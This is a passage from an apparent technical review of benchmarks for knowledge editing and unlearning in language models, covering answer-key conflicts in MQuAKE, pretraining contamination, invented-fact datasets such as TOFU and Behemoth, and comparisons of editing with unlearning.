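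The main worry with dangerous knowledge is that a model will combine facts for someone who couldn't do it themselves, even if those facts are public. A test that ignores deduction would miss this risk. But the supporting facts may include much of an ordinary biology course, and the results on Gemma suggest that removing them all could damage the model. Developers who can't accept that damage need a protection other than unlearning.

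## Wrong answers and conflicts inside the test set

A benchmark that tests dependent facts needs an answer key for the world after the edit. That key can be wrong even when every record is correct on its own. Take two records built on the invented graph:

| | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Mara Lindt works for: Orvel → Tessam | Tessam is based in: Lyon → Turin |
| Question | In which city is Lindt's employer based? | In which country is Tessam based? |
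| Answer before | Graz | France |
| Listed answer after | Lyon | Italy |

If the tester resets the model after each record, both listed answers are right. If one model receives both edits, Lindt works for Tessam and Tessam is in Turin, so the right answer to record A's question is Turin. In a *cross-record conflict* like this one, the edit in one record makes another record's listed answer wrong.

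Such a conflict can reward bad editing. A model that uses both edits answers "Turin" and fails record A, while a model that learned about Lindt's new job but missed Tessam's move answers "Lyon" and passes.

Two records can conflict only if the same model holds both edits, so the risk grows with the number of pairs of records edited into that model. A set of *k* records has *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 0 for one record, 4,950 for 100 records and about 4.5 million for 3,000.

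CounterFact mostly avoids the problem because its edit prompts and paraphrases test the edited fact. Only another edit to the same subject and relation can make that answer wrong, and MultiCounterFact, the version used in *K-Edit* (2025), leaves out such duplicates. Other edits can more easily make the answers to neighbourhood prompts wrong. For example, if another record changes the mother tongue of one of Danielle Darrieux's ten neighbours, "French" is no longer the right answer for that neighbour.

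### The 998 broken records in MQuAKE

Each MQuAKE question relies on a chain of two to four facts, and an edit from another record can interfere with any of them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) checked the 3,000 records that most papers use in *DeepEdit*. When all the edits were applied at once, 998 records had a listed answer that another record's edit had made wrong.

Wang and colleagues removed the records affected by conflicts and kept the other 2,002. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists the chain lengths of the remaining records. The original selection had 1,000 records of each length, so the removed records must have been 34 two-hop, 375 three-hop and 589 four-hop records.

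The table shows accuracy with GPT-3.5 when every record's edits are available. IKE and ICE put the edits in the prompt, and DeepEdit checks each reasoning step against the stored edits.

| Method | All 3,000 records | The 2,002 without conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| IKE | 8.3% | 11.0% |
| ICE | 8.5% | 11.5% |
| MeLLo | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| DeepEdit | 38.0% | 53.7% |

The order of the methods stays the same, but the best method gains most. DeepEdit passed about 1,140 of the 3,000 records and 1,075 of the 2,002. If it did equally well on the sound records both times, it passed only about 65 of the 998 broken ones, or 7%. The same calculation gives MeLLo 10%, so the better method seems to have done slightly worse on the broken records. (This is a rough estimate, since the smaller set also leaves fewer stored edits to search.)

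The removed records also had longer chains, so wrong answers don't explain the whole rise. DeepEdit's score still rose from 47.2% to 60.1% when only 100 records' edits were available at a time, which makes conflicts much rarer.

### Where the 33% and 76% come from

Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) audited the rest of the dataset in *MQuAKE-Remastered*. (This is a different Zhong from the one who built MQuAKE.) They report in the abstract that up to 33% or 76% of the dataset's questions and answers are corrupted. The 33% is the same 998 of 3,000 records.

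The 76% comes from a test that also includes questions from records whose edits the tester has *not* applied. Applying 100 of the 1,868 real changes made the old answers wrong in 1,421 other records, or 76% of the total. In a counterfactual example, one record makes the Indian actor Kamal Haasan a US citizen, and its question is about his country's capital. The question in another record, left unedited, is which continent his country is in, and the listed answer is still "Asia".

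For the 3,000 counterfactual records, the auditors counted these conflicts:

| Records edited at once | Edited records with a wrong answer | Unedited records with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 14 | 2,013 |
| 1,000 | 265 | 1,772 |
| 2,000 | 619 | 910 |
| 3,000 | 998 | 0 |

The numbers in the last column fall only because fewer unedited records remain. As a share of those remaining records, they rise from 69% at 100 edits to 91% at 2,000.

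The share of edited records with a wrong answer rises from 14% when 100 records are edited to 33% when 3,000 are. If every pair of records were equally likely to conflict, a share of 33% at 3,000 records would imply only about 1% at 100, so the conflicts must cluster around facts that appear in many chains.

Most of these "corrupted" answers are right when the tester applies one record at a time, as in the GPT-J results for ROME and MEMIT, so the word makes the problem sound more permanent than it is. The 76% also doesn't affect most published scores because, as the auditors point out, the usual procedure tests only edited records. They argue that it should test unedited records too, since users will ask about far more unedited facts than edited ones, but the old answer key would be nearly useless for that kind of test.

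Other errors don't depend on which edits are in force:

| Error | Example | Records among the 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The question omits part of the chain | It asks for Albert Mohler's religion instead of his employer's | 672 |
| Two edits contradict each other | Nintendo makes the Ford Mustang, and so does Fiat | 3 |
| Duplicate records | – | 4 |

The incomplete questions could affect results even when records are tested one at a time. If an edit gives Mohler a new employer, the new answer isn't the correct one to a question about his own religion. But the auditors found these questions by searching for synonyms of each relation, and they acknowledge their lists can't be complete, so the count of 672 may be too high.

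### Repairing the answer key

The auditors removed the duplicates, reconciled the contradictory edits, and had Llama-3.1-405B rewrite all the questions. They handled conflicts between records with *masking*, which means that before each question, their software hides any edit from another record that would change a link in the question's chain. For the question about the city of Lindt's employer, it hides Tessam's move to Turin, so "Lyon" is correct again.

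Masking works only for methods that store edits outside the weights, because an edit in the weights cannot be removed for one question and restored for the next. For weight editing, the auditors selected 6,334 records without conflicts, of which only 572 have four hops.

Masking also skips a case that would occur in real use, where a company stores both invented edits and needs the answer "Turin". Recomputing the answers from all the edits together would test this case, but some new chains would lead to an entity with no known next fact.

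Zhong and colleagues, who built MQuAKE, corrected a selection of its records in 2024. The corrected selection has no conflicts between edited records, but the auditors still count 633 incomplete questions in it, and it has 729 four-hop records instead of 1,000. Huang and colleagues tested JNO on 200 records from this selection, while Liu and colleagues used the 2,002 records from DeepEdit, so two scores on "MQuAKE" can come from different questions.

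Like MQuAKE, RippleEdits has records that conflict when many edits are applied together, and the auditors had to fix 124 such conflicts to use it that way. These conflicts aren't a fault in the original benchmark, because it tests one edit at a time.

### Scores and rankings after the repair

The auditors measured the effect of each repair with their own method, GWalk, which stores edits as a graph and looks up one relation at a time. With Llama-3.1-8B and all 3,000 records edited, GWalk scored 39.6% on the original data and 71.4% after they removed the conflicts between edited records. Rewriting the incomplete questions alone raised the score to 45.1%, and all the repairs together raised it to 71.5%.

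If the repair changed only the 998 broken records, GWalk's jump from 39.6% to 71.4% means it passed at least 954 of them (96%) afterward. But it passed at most 59% of the other 2,002, even though their chains are shorter on average. The repair probably made the test easier in some way beyond correcting the answers.

On Vicuna-7B with 1,000 records edited, the complete repair raised GWalk's score from 36.1% to 57.4% but MeLLo's only from 14.4% to 14.6%. The errors had therefore hidden much of the gap between a strong method and a weak one. The paper gives direct before-and-after scores only for these two methods, and GWalk led both times, so it doesn't show that the repair changed how methods rank.

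A reversal does appear when the auditors separate training records from held-out ones. PokeMQA, which trains some of its components on MQuAKE records, looks strong on the usual test. Liu and colleagues report 36.8% for it on the 2,002 records with Llama-3-8B, against 14.3% for MeLLo. These are the auditors' results for Vicuna-7B with all 6,334 conflict-free records edited:

| Method | Training records | Held-out records |
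|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 7.7% | 4.6% |
| PokeMQA | 30.8% | 3.3% |
| GWalk | 62.1% | 44.6% |

MeLLo and GWalk don't train on either group, so their lower scores in the last column suggest that the held-out records are harder. PokeMQA falls much further and ends up below MeLLo. The same reversal occurs with Mistral-7B.

### Gains that come from knowing the dataset

All of MQuAKE's questions use the same 37 relations. A system trained on some of the records can learn the common phrasings of questions about, for example, the headquarters of a creator's employer, and it will then split the test questions into the right steps more often. This raises its score even though it stores the edits no better, and the skill may not carry over to other relations.

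Access to solved MQuAKE records can raise a model's accuracy on the benchmark. IRAKE, a method proposed by Liu and colleagues, keeps a library of these records and shows the model the one most similar to each new question. With the same model (Llama-3-8B) and the same edits throughout, accuracy on the 2,002 records rose from 51.6% with no library to 55.2% with 500 solved records and 56.7% with 700. When IRAKE chose records at random from the library of 500, accuracy was only 52.6%, so most of the gain came from the similarity between the solved records and the test questions.

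Other methods, such as RAE and GLAME, look up facts in Wikidata, which is also the source of MQuAKE's chains. A benchmark built from another source might help them less. *MQuAKE-Remastered* says in its abstract that many methods overfit the dataset, but its discussion leaves open whether the shared source or the shared relations give an advantage. PokeMQA's collapse on held-out records is the best evidence that they sometimes do.

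The test records may not always be new to the method being tested. *Knowledge Editing with Dynamic Knowledge Graphs for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2024) describes training on all 9,218 counterfactual records and testing on the 3,000, with no overlap between the two. But both the auditors and MQuAKE's creators describe the 3,000 as a subset of the larger set.

### Corrections to answers that were already right

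Even when its answer key is correct, a benchmark can rest on a false assumption about what the model answers before editing. In zsRE, an unedited model often didn't give the listed answers for facts that edits were supposed to leave unchanged. A benchmark can also count an edit as a correction when the model already had the right answer.

In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested Llama2-7B on three common datasets before and after editing. FT-L and FT-M are two forms of fine-tuning.

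| Method | WikiData-recent | zsRE | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 47.4% | 37.5% | 61.4% |
| FT-L | 56.3% | 53.8% | 66.7% |
| ROME | 97.4% | 96.9% | 95.9% |
| FT-M | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Their own benchmark, HalluEditBench, includes only facts that the model got wrong. They took 143,557 triples from Wikidata, dropped those with more than one possible object, and turned the rest into questions for three models. Each model gave between 12,619 and 14,366 wrong answers, and they sampled about 2,000 of these per model. Every model therefore scores 0% on its sampled questions before editing.

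FT-M then corrected only about 60% of the errors on Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. Across the three models it generally ranked below MEMIT and ROME, although it had beaten both on the older datasets. GRACE and a method that puts the new fact in the prompt ranked highest, but GRACE did worse on reworded questions than the unedited models did.

The missing check explains less of this drop than the paper suggests. If FT-M scores 100% on WikiData-recent, it must have corrected every answer the model had wrong there, so its fall to 60% must come from something else, such as harder facts or stricter scoring. The check matters much more for FT-L, whose score of 56.3% is only 8.9 points above the unedited model's 47.4%. If FT-L kept all the right answers, it corrected only about 17% of the wrong ones.

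HalluEditBench also shows that one wrong answer doesn't prove that a model doesn't know a fact. The unedited models answered some rewordings correctly, as well as some multi-hop questions that depended on the fact they had got wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised those multi-hop answers. The models may also have been lucky. A model that wrongly places Orvel in Vienna will still correctly say that Lindt's employer is in Austria.

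### Requests to forget what the model never learned

Unlearning has a similar problem, because a removal request can omit facts the model has learned and include facts it hasn't. Suppose Lindt asks for the removal of her employer and her salary, but the model has learned her employer and her job title and was never trained on her salary.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, created this mismatch on purpose. They used TOFU, a dataset of 200 invented authors with twenty questions each, and chose 20 as targets. For each target, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten questions, five of which the later request would include. They left five others out of training but could add them to the request. They also trained the model on all the questions about the other 180 authors.

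They then ran 60 steps of gradient ascent. The table shows the average probability the model gave to the right answers:

| Facts | Before | After a request for learned facts only | After a request that adds unlearned facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but not requested, same authors | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Learned, other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

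("Unlearned" in the last heading means the model never learned them.) Adding these facts to the request hardly improved the intended forgetting but did much more damage to the model's knowledge of the other authors. With the narrower request, the targets' unrequested facts lost only slightly more probability than facts about other people. So a request that omits Lindt's job title would probably leave it about as accessible as anyone else's.

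Kim and colleagues trace the damage to the direction of the weight changes. Let each *g* be the direction that raises a group's loss fastest, and η the step size. Because the two halves of the larger request are equal in size, one step changes the loss on the facts to keep by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{keep}}\approx\frac{\eta}{2}\big(g_{\text{learned}}\cdot g_{\text{keep}}+g_{\text{never learned}}\cdot g_{\text{keep}}\big)$$

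The second product was much larger. One likely reason is that the push on an answer's token is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's current probability. The push starts at 0.01 for a token the model is 99% sure of, but at 0.95 for a token it gives 5%, even though there is nothing to forget in the second case. The experiment lacks a control that adds the same number of *learned* facts to the request, so some of the damage may come from the larger request alone.

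Their remedy, CONFS, asks the model what it knows about a person, follows up on details, and drops answers that the model doesn't repeat consistently. In the resulting forget set, 54% of the facts were still outside TOFU's training data, compared with 91% when a model recalled facts freely. Gradient ascent raised the loss on facts the model should keep by 0.11 with CONFS and by 3.53 with free recall. Some of the 54% may be stable false beliefs, which someone in Arve Hjalmar Holmen's position would want removed too.

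### Filtering the questions for each model

The obvious remedy is to check what each model knows and drop the questions that depend on facts it doesn't know. Zhong and colleagues did this for GPT-J, but Vicuna-7B could recall every fact in only 62.4% of the records, so its failures are harder to interpret. *ACE* (2025) goes further and keeps only questions that the base model consistently reasons through correctly.

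This makes the test valid for that model, and it is fair to competing editing methods as long as the check comes before any edit. All the methods are then tested on the same questions, unlike in RippleEdits, where the filter depends partly on which edits succeeded.

Comparing models is another matter. Suppose editing corrects 90% of errors about well-known facts and 50% of errors about obscure ones, whichever model it is applied to. A weak model has 40 errors of each kind, and a strong one has 10 about well-known facts and 40 about obscure ones:

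| Model | Errors tested | Errors corrected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80 | 36 + 20 = 56 | 70% |
| Strong | 50 | 9 + 20 = 29 | 58% |

The strong model looks harder to edit only because its remaining errors are about obscure facts. HalluEditBench uses a separate question set for each model, so this effect could distort its comparisons between models.

Scoring all the models only on the questions that suit every model would remove the difference, but may leave very few questions. If each of three models independently passes the check on 60% of the questions, only about 22% remain, and for tests that require prior knowledge, these will mostly be about famous people and places. It seems better to report each model's score on both the shared questions and its own set, along with how many questions the filter removed.

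## Test facts the model has already seen

Suppose Mara Lindt really left Orvel for Tessam in 2022, and an editing benchmark from that year includes her move. A model trained in 2026 may well have been trained on text that mentions it. If so, it will answer "Tessam" before any edit, and an editing method that does nothing will pass the test for that record.

*Pretraining contamination* means that a model's training data contains the test items or the facts they test. In ordinary question answering, researchers worry mostly about the items, because a model that has memorised the answer to a maths problem gets credit for a skill it may lack. But a model that has read who runs a country knows the answer, which is what a factual quiz is meant to test. An editing benchmark measures a change in the model, so having the fact in the training data is a problem however it was worded, and keeping the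 benchmark's questions out of that data wouldn't help.

For unlearning, the fact has to be in the training data, or there is nothing to remove. But nobody knows everywhere it appears, so it is hard to retrain a reference model on data that excludes it. Xu and colleagues call unlearning exact only if it produces the same distribution of possible weights as that retraining would, so giving the same answers to a list of prompts is not enough. To build that reference for F1, a developer would have to find every page that names Lindt's employer, including old conference programmes. If the forget set misses some of those pages, the retrained model still contains the fact, and so may an unlearned model that matches it perfectly.

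### How a set of real changes ages

MQuAKE's real changes from 2021 to 2023 were new to GPT-J, which came out in 2021, but a later model may have already seen the facts it is tested on. In *AKEW* (2024), a method that puts edits in the prompt held up better with Vicuna than with GPT-J on WikiUpdate, a set of real updates. The paper suggests that this was probably because Vicuna's fine-tuning data was newer than the updates.

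Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, provide a direct measurement. They put MQuAKE's questions to two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, before and after editing. The models wrote out their reasoning, and another language model judged the answers. These are the shares of two-hop records that passed with the *new* answer, in percent:

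| Method | Llama, real changes | Llama, false edits | Qwen, real changes | Qwen, false edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 52.3 | 1.5 | 60.8 | 1.5 |
| MEMIT | 53.3 | 10.3 | 70.5 | 31.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 54.8 | 14.0 | 44.3 | 31.3 |
| WISE | 67.8 | 35.0 | 55.8 | 7.8 |

Without any edit, both models passed more than half of the records based on real changes. On three-hop records they passed 59.5% and 64.0%. Some of these passes may be guesses, since a true answer is easier to guess than a false one, but guessing probably doesn't explain most of a gap of more than 50 points.

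Someone who saw only MEMIT's scores on Llama would conclude that it handles real changes five times as well as false ones. In fact it added 1.0 point to the first score and 8.8 points to the second. If a share *c* of the records pass before editing and all of them still pass afterward, the share of the remaining records that a method fixed is

$$s=\frac{S-c}{1-c}$$

where *S* is the score after editing. For MEMIT on Qwen, this gives 25% for real changes and 30% for false ones, although the raw scores are 70.5% and 31.3%.

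AlphaEdit and WISE lowered Qwen's score on real changes, so editing a fact that a model already has can make its answers worse. A benchmark that reports only scores after editing would also fail to show this drop.

A record's updated answer can also become outdated. One of MQuAKE's real changes replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as the UK's leader. Sunak left office in 2024, so a model with more recent knowledge fails this record, and editing its answer to Sunak makes the model less accurate.

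A single question before the edit does not always reveal whether the model has already seen a fact. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a Vietnamese benchmark built from an administrative reform, cites a study that tested four open-weight models on who holds various offices. In 4.1% to 10.3% of the changes studied, the models preferred the former office-holder although the newer name was still recoverable. Adding a one-line date before the question brought back the newer name in 61% to 81% of these cases. An edit to such a fact only has to make the model prefer one answer it already has over another. Testers can check for this by asking the question both with and without a date.

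### False edits and the model's objections

Counterfactual edits avoid contamination almost completely, as the 1.5% baselines show. But many questions about their consequences have no true answer, such as what nationality an English-speaking Danielle Darrieux would have. A false fact also competes with everything the model learned about the subject in training.

*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common this competition is by counting the Wikipedia articles that mention both an edit's subject and its original object. For 38.4% of MQuAKE's counterfactual edits and 10.2% of CounterFact's, at least 1,000 articles mention both. One such edit moves the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania, which leaves its place in European football unclear. After fine-tuning on edits of this kind, Llama-3.1-8B answered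 only 17.9% of questions about related facts correctly. That figure doesn't show how much the competition contributed to the errors, because the model might do badly on related questions after any edit.

Li and colleagues tested the conflict by making an unedited model begin its reply with the false answer and then continue. Qwen retracted the answer in up to 95.6% of cases. For example, it wrote that the actress Kelly McGillis is a citizen of Austria and immediately added that this was incorrect. When the prompt included an invented news story that explained the change, the rate fell to 6.6%.

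Li and colleagues see this as a flaw in any method that inserts a bare fact without a reason for the change. But the unedited model was right that McGillis is American. Benchmarks of false edits therefore partly measure how well a method stops a model from correctly contradicting the edit. Such contradictions may be less common when a developer only wants to update the name of a prime minister. On two-hop records, Llama's output contradicted itself after 24.2% of MEMIT's successful false edits and 6.3% of its successful real ones. Contamination could have produced part of that gap, since Llama had already learned many of the real changes.

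### WikiBigEdit

A benchmark built from real changes stays useful if someone keeps collecting new ones. Thede, Roth and colleagues automated this collection in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (2025). Their software compares two snapshots of Wikidata, keeps the triples that are new or different in the later one, and drops any subject-relation pair that has several objects. Language models then turn the remaining triples into questions. The first version of the benchmark, WikiBigEdit, has 506,035 question-answer pairs from eight intervals between February and July 2024.

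WikiBigEdit tests each update with a rewording, a version in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective, and a question about a similar fact that should stay the same. It also has two-hop questions that join two updates, such as that the podcast is named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. Only about 3.9% of the updates can be joined like this. Both facts must come from the updates, so the benchmark has no questions like the one about Lindt's move, which joins a new employer to a location the model already knew.

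Before any updates, five models with 7 or 8 billion weights failed on about 82% of the pairs. However, some triples newly added to Wikidata describe old facts. One question asks for the doctoral adviser of Omar Khayyám, who died in the twelfth century, and another asks which continent Krasnodar is in. Only 10,409 of the pairs have dates, and many of these concern facts older than the interval in which they appeared. The failures therefore include both recent events and old facts that the models had never learned. Both can test whether a method inserts a fact, but an obscure old fact is a weaker test of whether a method replaces one, because the model may have no firm earlier answer to replace.

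Thede and colleagues applied the updates in sequence:

- ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred edits.
- WISE lasted longer, but within 10,000 edits its accuracy had fallen to about the level of the unedited model.
- Fine-tuning with LoRA did better than the editing methods for roughly the first 100,000 updates and then declined. Blending the newly trained weights with the earlier ones after each interval prevented most of that decline.
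- Retrieval did best. It stored every question with its answer and put the two closest matches in the prompt, which at most doubled the time needed to answer.

Retrieval was almost perfect on the original questions, as expected, since the memory contains those questions. It scored 78.6% on the rewordings and 66.2% on the questions in character. It hardly improved on the unedited models for two-hop questions. It found both necessary facts for only 10% of these questions, probably because the question doesn't name the entity that links the two facts.

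WikiBigEdit's first version ends in July 2024, so many models released in 2026 have probably seen its facts. The software can produce a newer version, but somebody has to run it and check the result. Updating the benchmark also makes models harder to compare, as Zheng and colleagues point out. If a 2024 model takes the 2024 version and a 2026 model takes the 2026 version, a difference in their scores may come from differences in the questions.

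### AntiLeakBench and old facts in new text

A common way to avoid contamination is to use only text published after a model's *cutoff*, the date at which its training data ends. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) object in *AntiLeakBench* that new text can contain old knowledge. For example, a coding problem posted this month may repeat one from years ago. They also note that RealTimeQA and KoLA, two earlier benchmarks meant to be updated regularly, had barely been updated recently, which they attribute to the human labour involved.

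AntiLeakBench selects facts by the date they became true. For each subject and relation, its software sorts Wikidata's entries by start date and looks for one that begins after the model's cutoff and has a different object from the old entry. For example, Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami has a start date of 15 July 2023. Requiring a different object excludes players who return to their former club. The software then finds a version of a Wikipedia article, saved after the start date, whose summary mentions both the subject and the new object. Human checkers judged about 97% of the answers in a sample correct.

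Wu and colleagues call the resulting questions strictly free of contamination, which is a little too strong, because people write about many changes before they take effect. Messi announced his move in early June 2023, for example, so training data that ended that month could mention it. Leaving a gap of several months after the cutoff would make this less likely.

Wu and colleagues tested twelve models on questions that came with the supporting article. Accuracy commonly dropped for facts from after a model's cutoff, even though the article contained the answer. They take this as a sign of contamination in the earlier questions. The drop could also occur because the article contradicts what the model learned, and the model gives its old answer. Their multiple-choice questions can help separate the two causes because they include the outdated answer as an option.

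AntiLeakBench tests reading rather than editing, but its selection rule would suit an editing benchmark well because it supplies an old object that the model may have learned and a true new object that was probably not in its training data.

### Invented authors and invented futures

A tester can also invent the facts. TOFU, an unlearning benchmark from 2024, uses fictitious authors, and *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes it as a standard testbed. As *KUDA* (2026) explains, researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. They fine-tune a second copy only on the authors that the first should remember. The second copy was never trained on the forget set, so it provides a clean reference for how a model without that knowledge answers. Researchers also ask about real authors and general world facts to test for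 wider damage.

PISTOL, also from 2024, generates datasets of invented facts and lets the tester vary how densely those facts are connected, because a fact with many links to others may be harder to remove than an isolated one.

A model can sometimes guess invented facts it has never seen. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) found that Gemma 2 9B answered well over 63% of TOFU's multiple-choice questions correctly without any training on the dataset's invented authors. One question asks how an author uses her Chilean background in her novels, which rules out the two wrong options that say the novels have nothing to do with it. TOFU has also been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on it.

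Zheng and colleagues invented future events instead. Their benchmark, ParallelEvents, covers 41 events between 2030 and 2035, including elections, typhoons and a football World Cup. Language models drafted the events from Wikidata's records of similar ones, and people checked them for contradictions, such as two disasters at the same place and time. They had to correct about 35% of the entities by hand. In return, the invented facts mostly don't contradict anything the model has learned, unlike a British move to Oceania. (This will stop being true once the real events take place.)

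Methods that had done well on MQuAKE did badly here. On Llama-3.1-8B, MeLLo, GWalk and similar retrieval methods averaged 17.1% and declined to answer 72.5% of the time. Zheng and colleagues report that these methods often failed to find the relevant facts, and that the model sometimes declined even when given the facts. Declining may be reasonable when a question is about a tournament in 2034, so part of the low score may be due to the future setting rather than the methods.

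### Behemoth's fully specified data

TOFU adds invented facts to a model already trained on a large part of the internet. *Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) trains small models from scratch on only invented triples, so researchers can know exactly what the model has seen, how often, and which facts imply which others.

The models have 31 million weights and six layers. In the simplest dataset, each of 120,000 subjects has six relations, and each relation has one of 400 objects chosen at random. The fact (125, 2, 48), for example, means that relation 2 of subject 125 has object 48. Subjects, relations and objects use separate tokens, so a shared word can't cause the model to confuse two unrelated facts. Training continues until the model has seen every fact 460 times and recalls about 95% of them.

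Two further datasets contain dependent facts. In one, the first relation always determines the second. In the other, the facts form triangles, such as "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield", and the model trains on all three. Iofinova and Alistarh then changed single facts with fine-tuning and with ROME:

| Dataset | Subjects the model could store | Success on the edited fact | Success on the dependent fact |
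|---|---|---|---|
| Independent facts | 120,000 | about 95% with ROME | – |
| Two relations that always agree | 170,000 | 100% with ROME | 90% with ROME |
| Triangles | 80,000 | complete | practically 0% |

In the last row, edits seem not to have propagated at all, apparently because the model had stored most people's cities separately from their employers. If so, changing an employer couldn't change the city, however good the editing method was. A model that derived Mary's city from her employer would need very little extra capacity, since the locations of all the employers take up only about 41,000 bits, compared with about 21 million for the independent facts. Yet this model could store only two thirds as many subjects as before, and training five times longer on 120,000 subjects raised accuracy to only 85% to 88%. With a model trained on ordinary text, a tester can rarely tell whether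 an edit failed to propagate because the facts were stored separately or because the edit was bad.

Behemoth also tests a kind of forgetting by fine-tuning the model to give every subject the same object for one relation. Training on 5% of the subjects changed the object for nearly all of them, but accuracy on the other facts fell to between 70% and 80%. When two relations always agreed, full fine-tuning on the first barely changed the second, so anyone could still recover the forgotten value from the second.

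The best layer to edit depended on the method. ROME worked best on the first layer. Tracing which internal states restore a correct answer, as Meng and colleagues did for ROME, also pointed to that layer. Fine-tuning often preserved more of the other facts when it changed the last layer.

This precision requires a less realistic setup. The models are tiny by 2026 standards, store tables rather than prose, and are nearly at capacity. Larger models trained on thousands of different sentences about the same company may be more likely to learn the general rule.

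### Knowledge from brief fine-tuning

Iofinova and Alistarh avoid fine-tuned facts because a model may store them differently from facts it learned early in training. If it does, success on TOFU is weak evidence that a method can remove Lindt's employer from a model that learned it in pretraining.

Chew, Lu and colleagues (October 2026) tested this in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, using models that take both images and text. They fine-tuned the models on invented people and landmarks, then compared how well the models unlearned these with how well they unlearned real faces and landmarks they knew from pretraining. With the same unlearning method (NPO) and settings, performance on the fine-tuned knowledge dropped sharply within one pass through the forget set, while the pretrained knowledge faded much more slowly on both models tested.

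They also give a mathematical argument. To forget fine-tuned knowledge at no cost to other knowledge, it is enough to return to the weights from before the fine-tuning. Pretrained knowledge has no such earlier version to return to. Let γ be the required fall in the score on the target. Under their assumptions, the loss of other knowledge is then at least

$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

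where μ, *K* and ε₀ are constants. This is above zero only if γ is greater than 2*K*ε₀/μ, so it applies to substantial forgetting and not to a slight weakening. The first half of the argument doesn't fit TOFU exactly, because returning to the original weights would also erase the authors the model should keep. Fine-tuning again on those authors would bring them back, which is how TOFU makes its reference model.

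The experiment leaves some doubt about the cause. A model has probably seen a real landmark in many photographs and captions, and an invented one in far fewer. That variety may make its knowledge of the real landmark more durable, regardless of the stage of training at which the model learned it. If so, fine-tuning on many varied descriptions of each author would make TOFU more realistic.

The results of Chew and colleagues also don't settle the question for text-only models. In the two-hop experiments described earlier, such models could combine a fine-tuned invented fact with a real one but not with another invented one. This suggests that fine-tuned facts are less available for reasoning, so datasets of invented facts would make leaks by deduction look rarer than they are. The experiments don't show that fine-tuned facts are easier to remove.

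Researchers can also plant known material during pretraining. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) applies unlearning to a model with 2.7 billion weights, trained from scratch on 210 billion tokens. Bordt and Pawelczyk had inserted sequences with a known pattern of noise into its training data. The test used 48 sequences from the last tenth of training, because recent ones leave the strongest trace. These sequences aren't facts, and no other facts follow from them. Planting F1 to F8 in the same way would give a tester pretrained facts with known links, but to get a clean reference for F1, the tester would have to repeat the pretraining without it.

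## Comparing editing and unlearning on the same facts

A developer who wants a model to stop naming Orvel as Mara Lindt's employer could edit F1 or unlearn it. Existing benchmarks give little help with this choice because nearly all test only one of these methods.

Editing papers mostly report how often the new object replaces the old one and how well neighbouring facts survive. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025), for example, still combines the efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores in the harmonic mean that Meng and colleagues used in 2022. That number doesn't fall if the edited model still describes Lindt as Orvel's chief chemist. Unlearning papers report how much of the forget set a model still answers and how much of the retain set it has lost. Those numbers usually don't fall if the model replaces Orvel with a made-up company. These metrics therefore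 measure how well editing inserts facts and how well unlearning suppresses them, but miss the weaknesses of each method.

Scores from one field also can't be used directly in the other. CounterFact's efficacy test only requires Tessam to be more probable than Orvel. Suppose unlearning lowers the probability of Orvel to 0.0001 while Tessam stays at 0.001. The model names neither company, but CounterFact would record a successful edit. Conversely, a model that answers "Tessam" passes any forgetting test that only checks for the word "Orvel".

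*Resolving Editing-Unlearning Conflicts* (2025) applies editing and unlearning to the same models but uses a separate set of facts for each. Dahal and colleagues test both kinds of method on the same Wikidata facts, but use the editing methods only to make models forget.

### One formula with two targets

KnowledgeSmith, which Luo and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, is a much larger attempt at a direct comparison. It extends the common objective to

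$$\theta'=\arg\min_{\theta'}\;L_{\text{task}}(\theta';Q^{+})+\lambda_{\text{pres}}\,L_{\text{pres}}(\theta';Q^{-})+\lambda_{\text{reg}}\,R(\theta',\theta)$$

Here *Q*⁺ contains the probes whose answers should change and *Q*⁻ those whose answers should stay the same. The first term now compares the model's answers on *Q*⁺ with a target distribution, and the new term *R* penalises large changes to the weights.

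Editing and unlearning differ only in the target. When someone edits F1, the target puts nearly all the probability on Tessam. When someone unlearns it, the target is neutral, as if the sentence "Mara Lindt works for" ended in a blank. The city of Lindt's employer belongs in *Q*⁺ either way, with Lyon as the target after the edit and no particular city after unlearning. (Gradient ascent fits this scheme badly, because it has no target to reach.)

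To fill the two sets, Luo and colleagues had GPT-4o build one knowledge graph each for biology, economics, history and physics. GPT-4o also sorted the nodes into a *root* level of broad concepts, an *intermediate* level of subtopics and a *leaf* level of specific cases. The multiple-choice questions have four options each and come in six types: direct, reverse, multi-hop, comparison, conflict and contextual.

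### Collateral change and residual retention

Two measures are meant to show how far an intervention spreads. Both are averages over a set *Q* of questions related to the changed fact:

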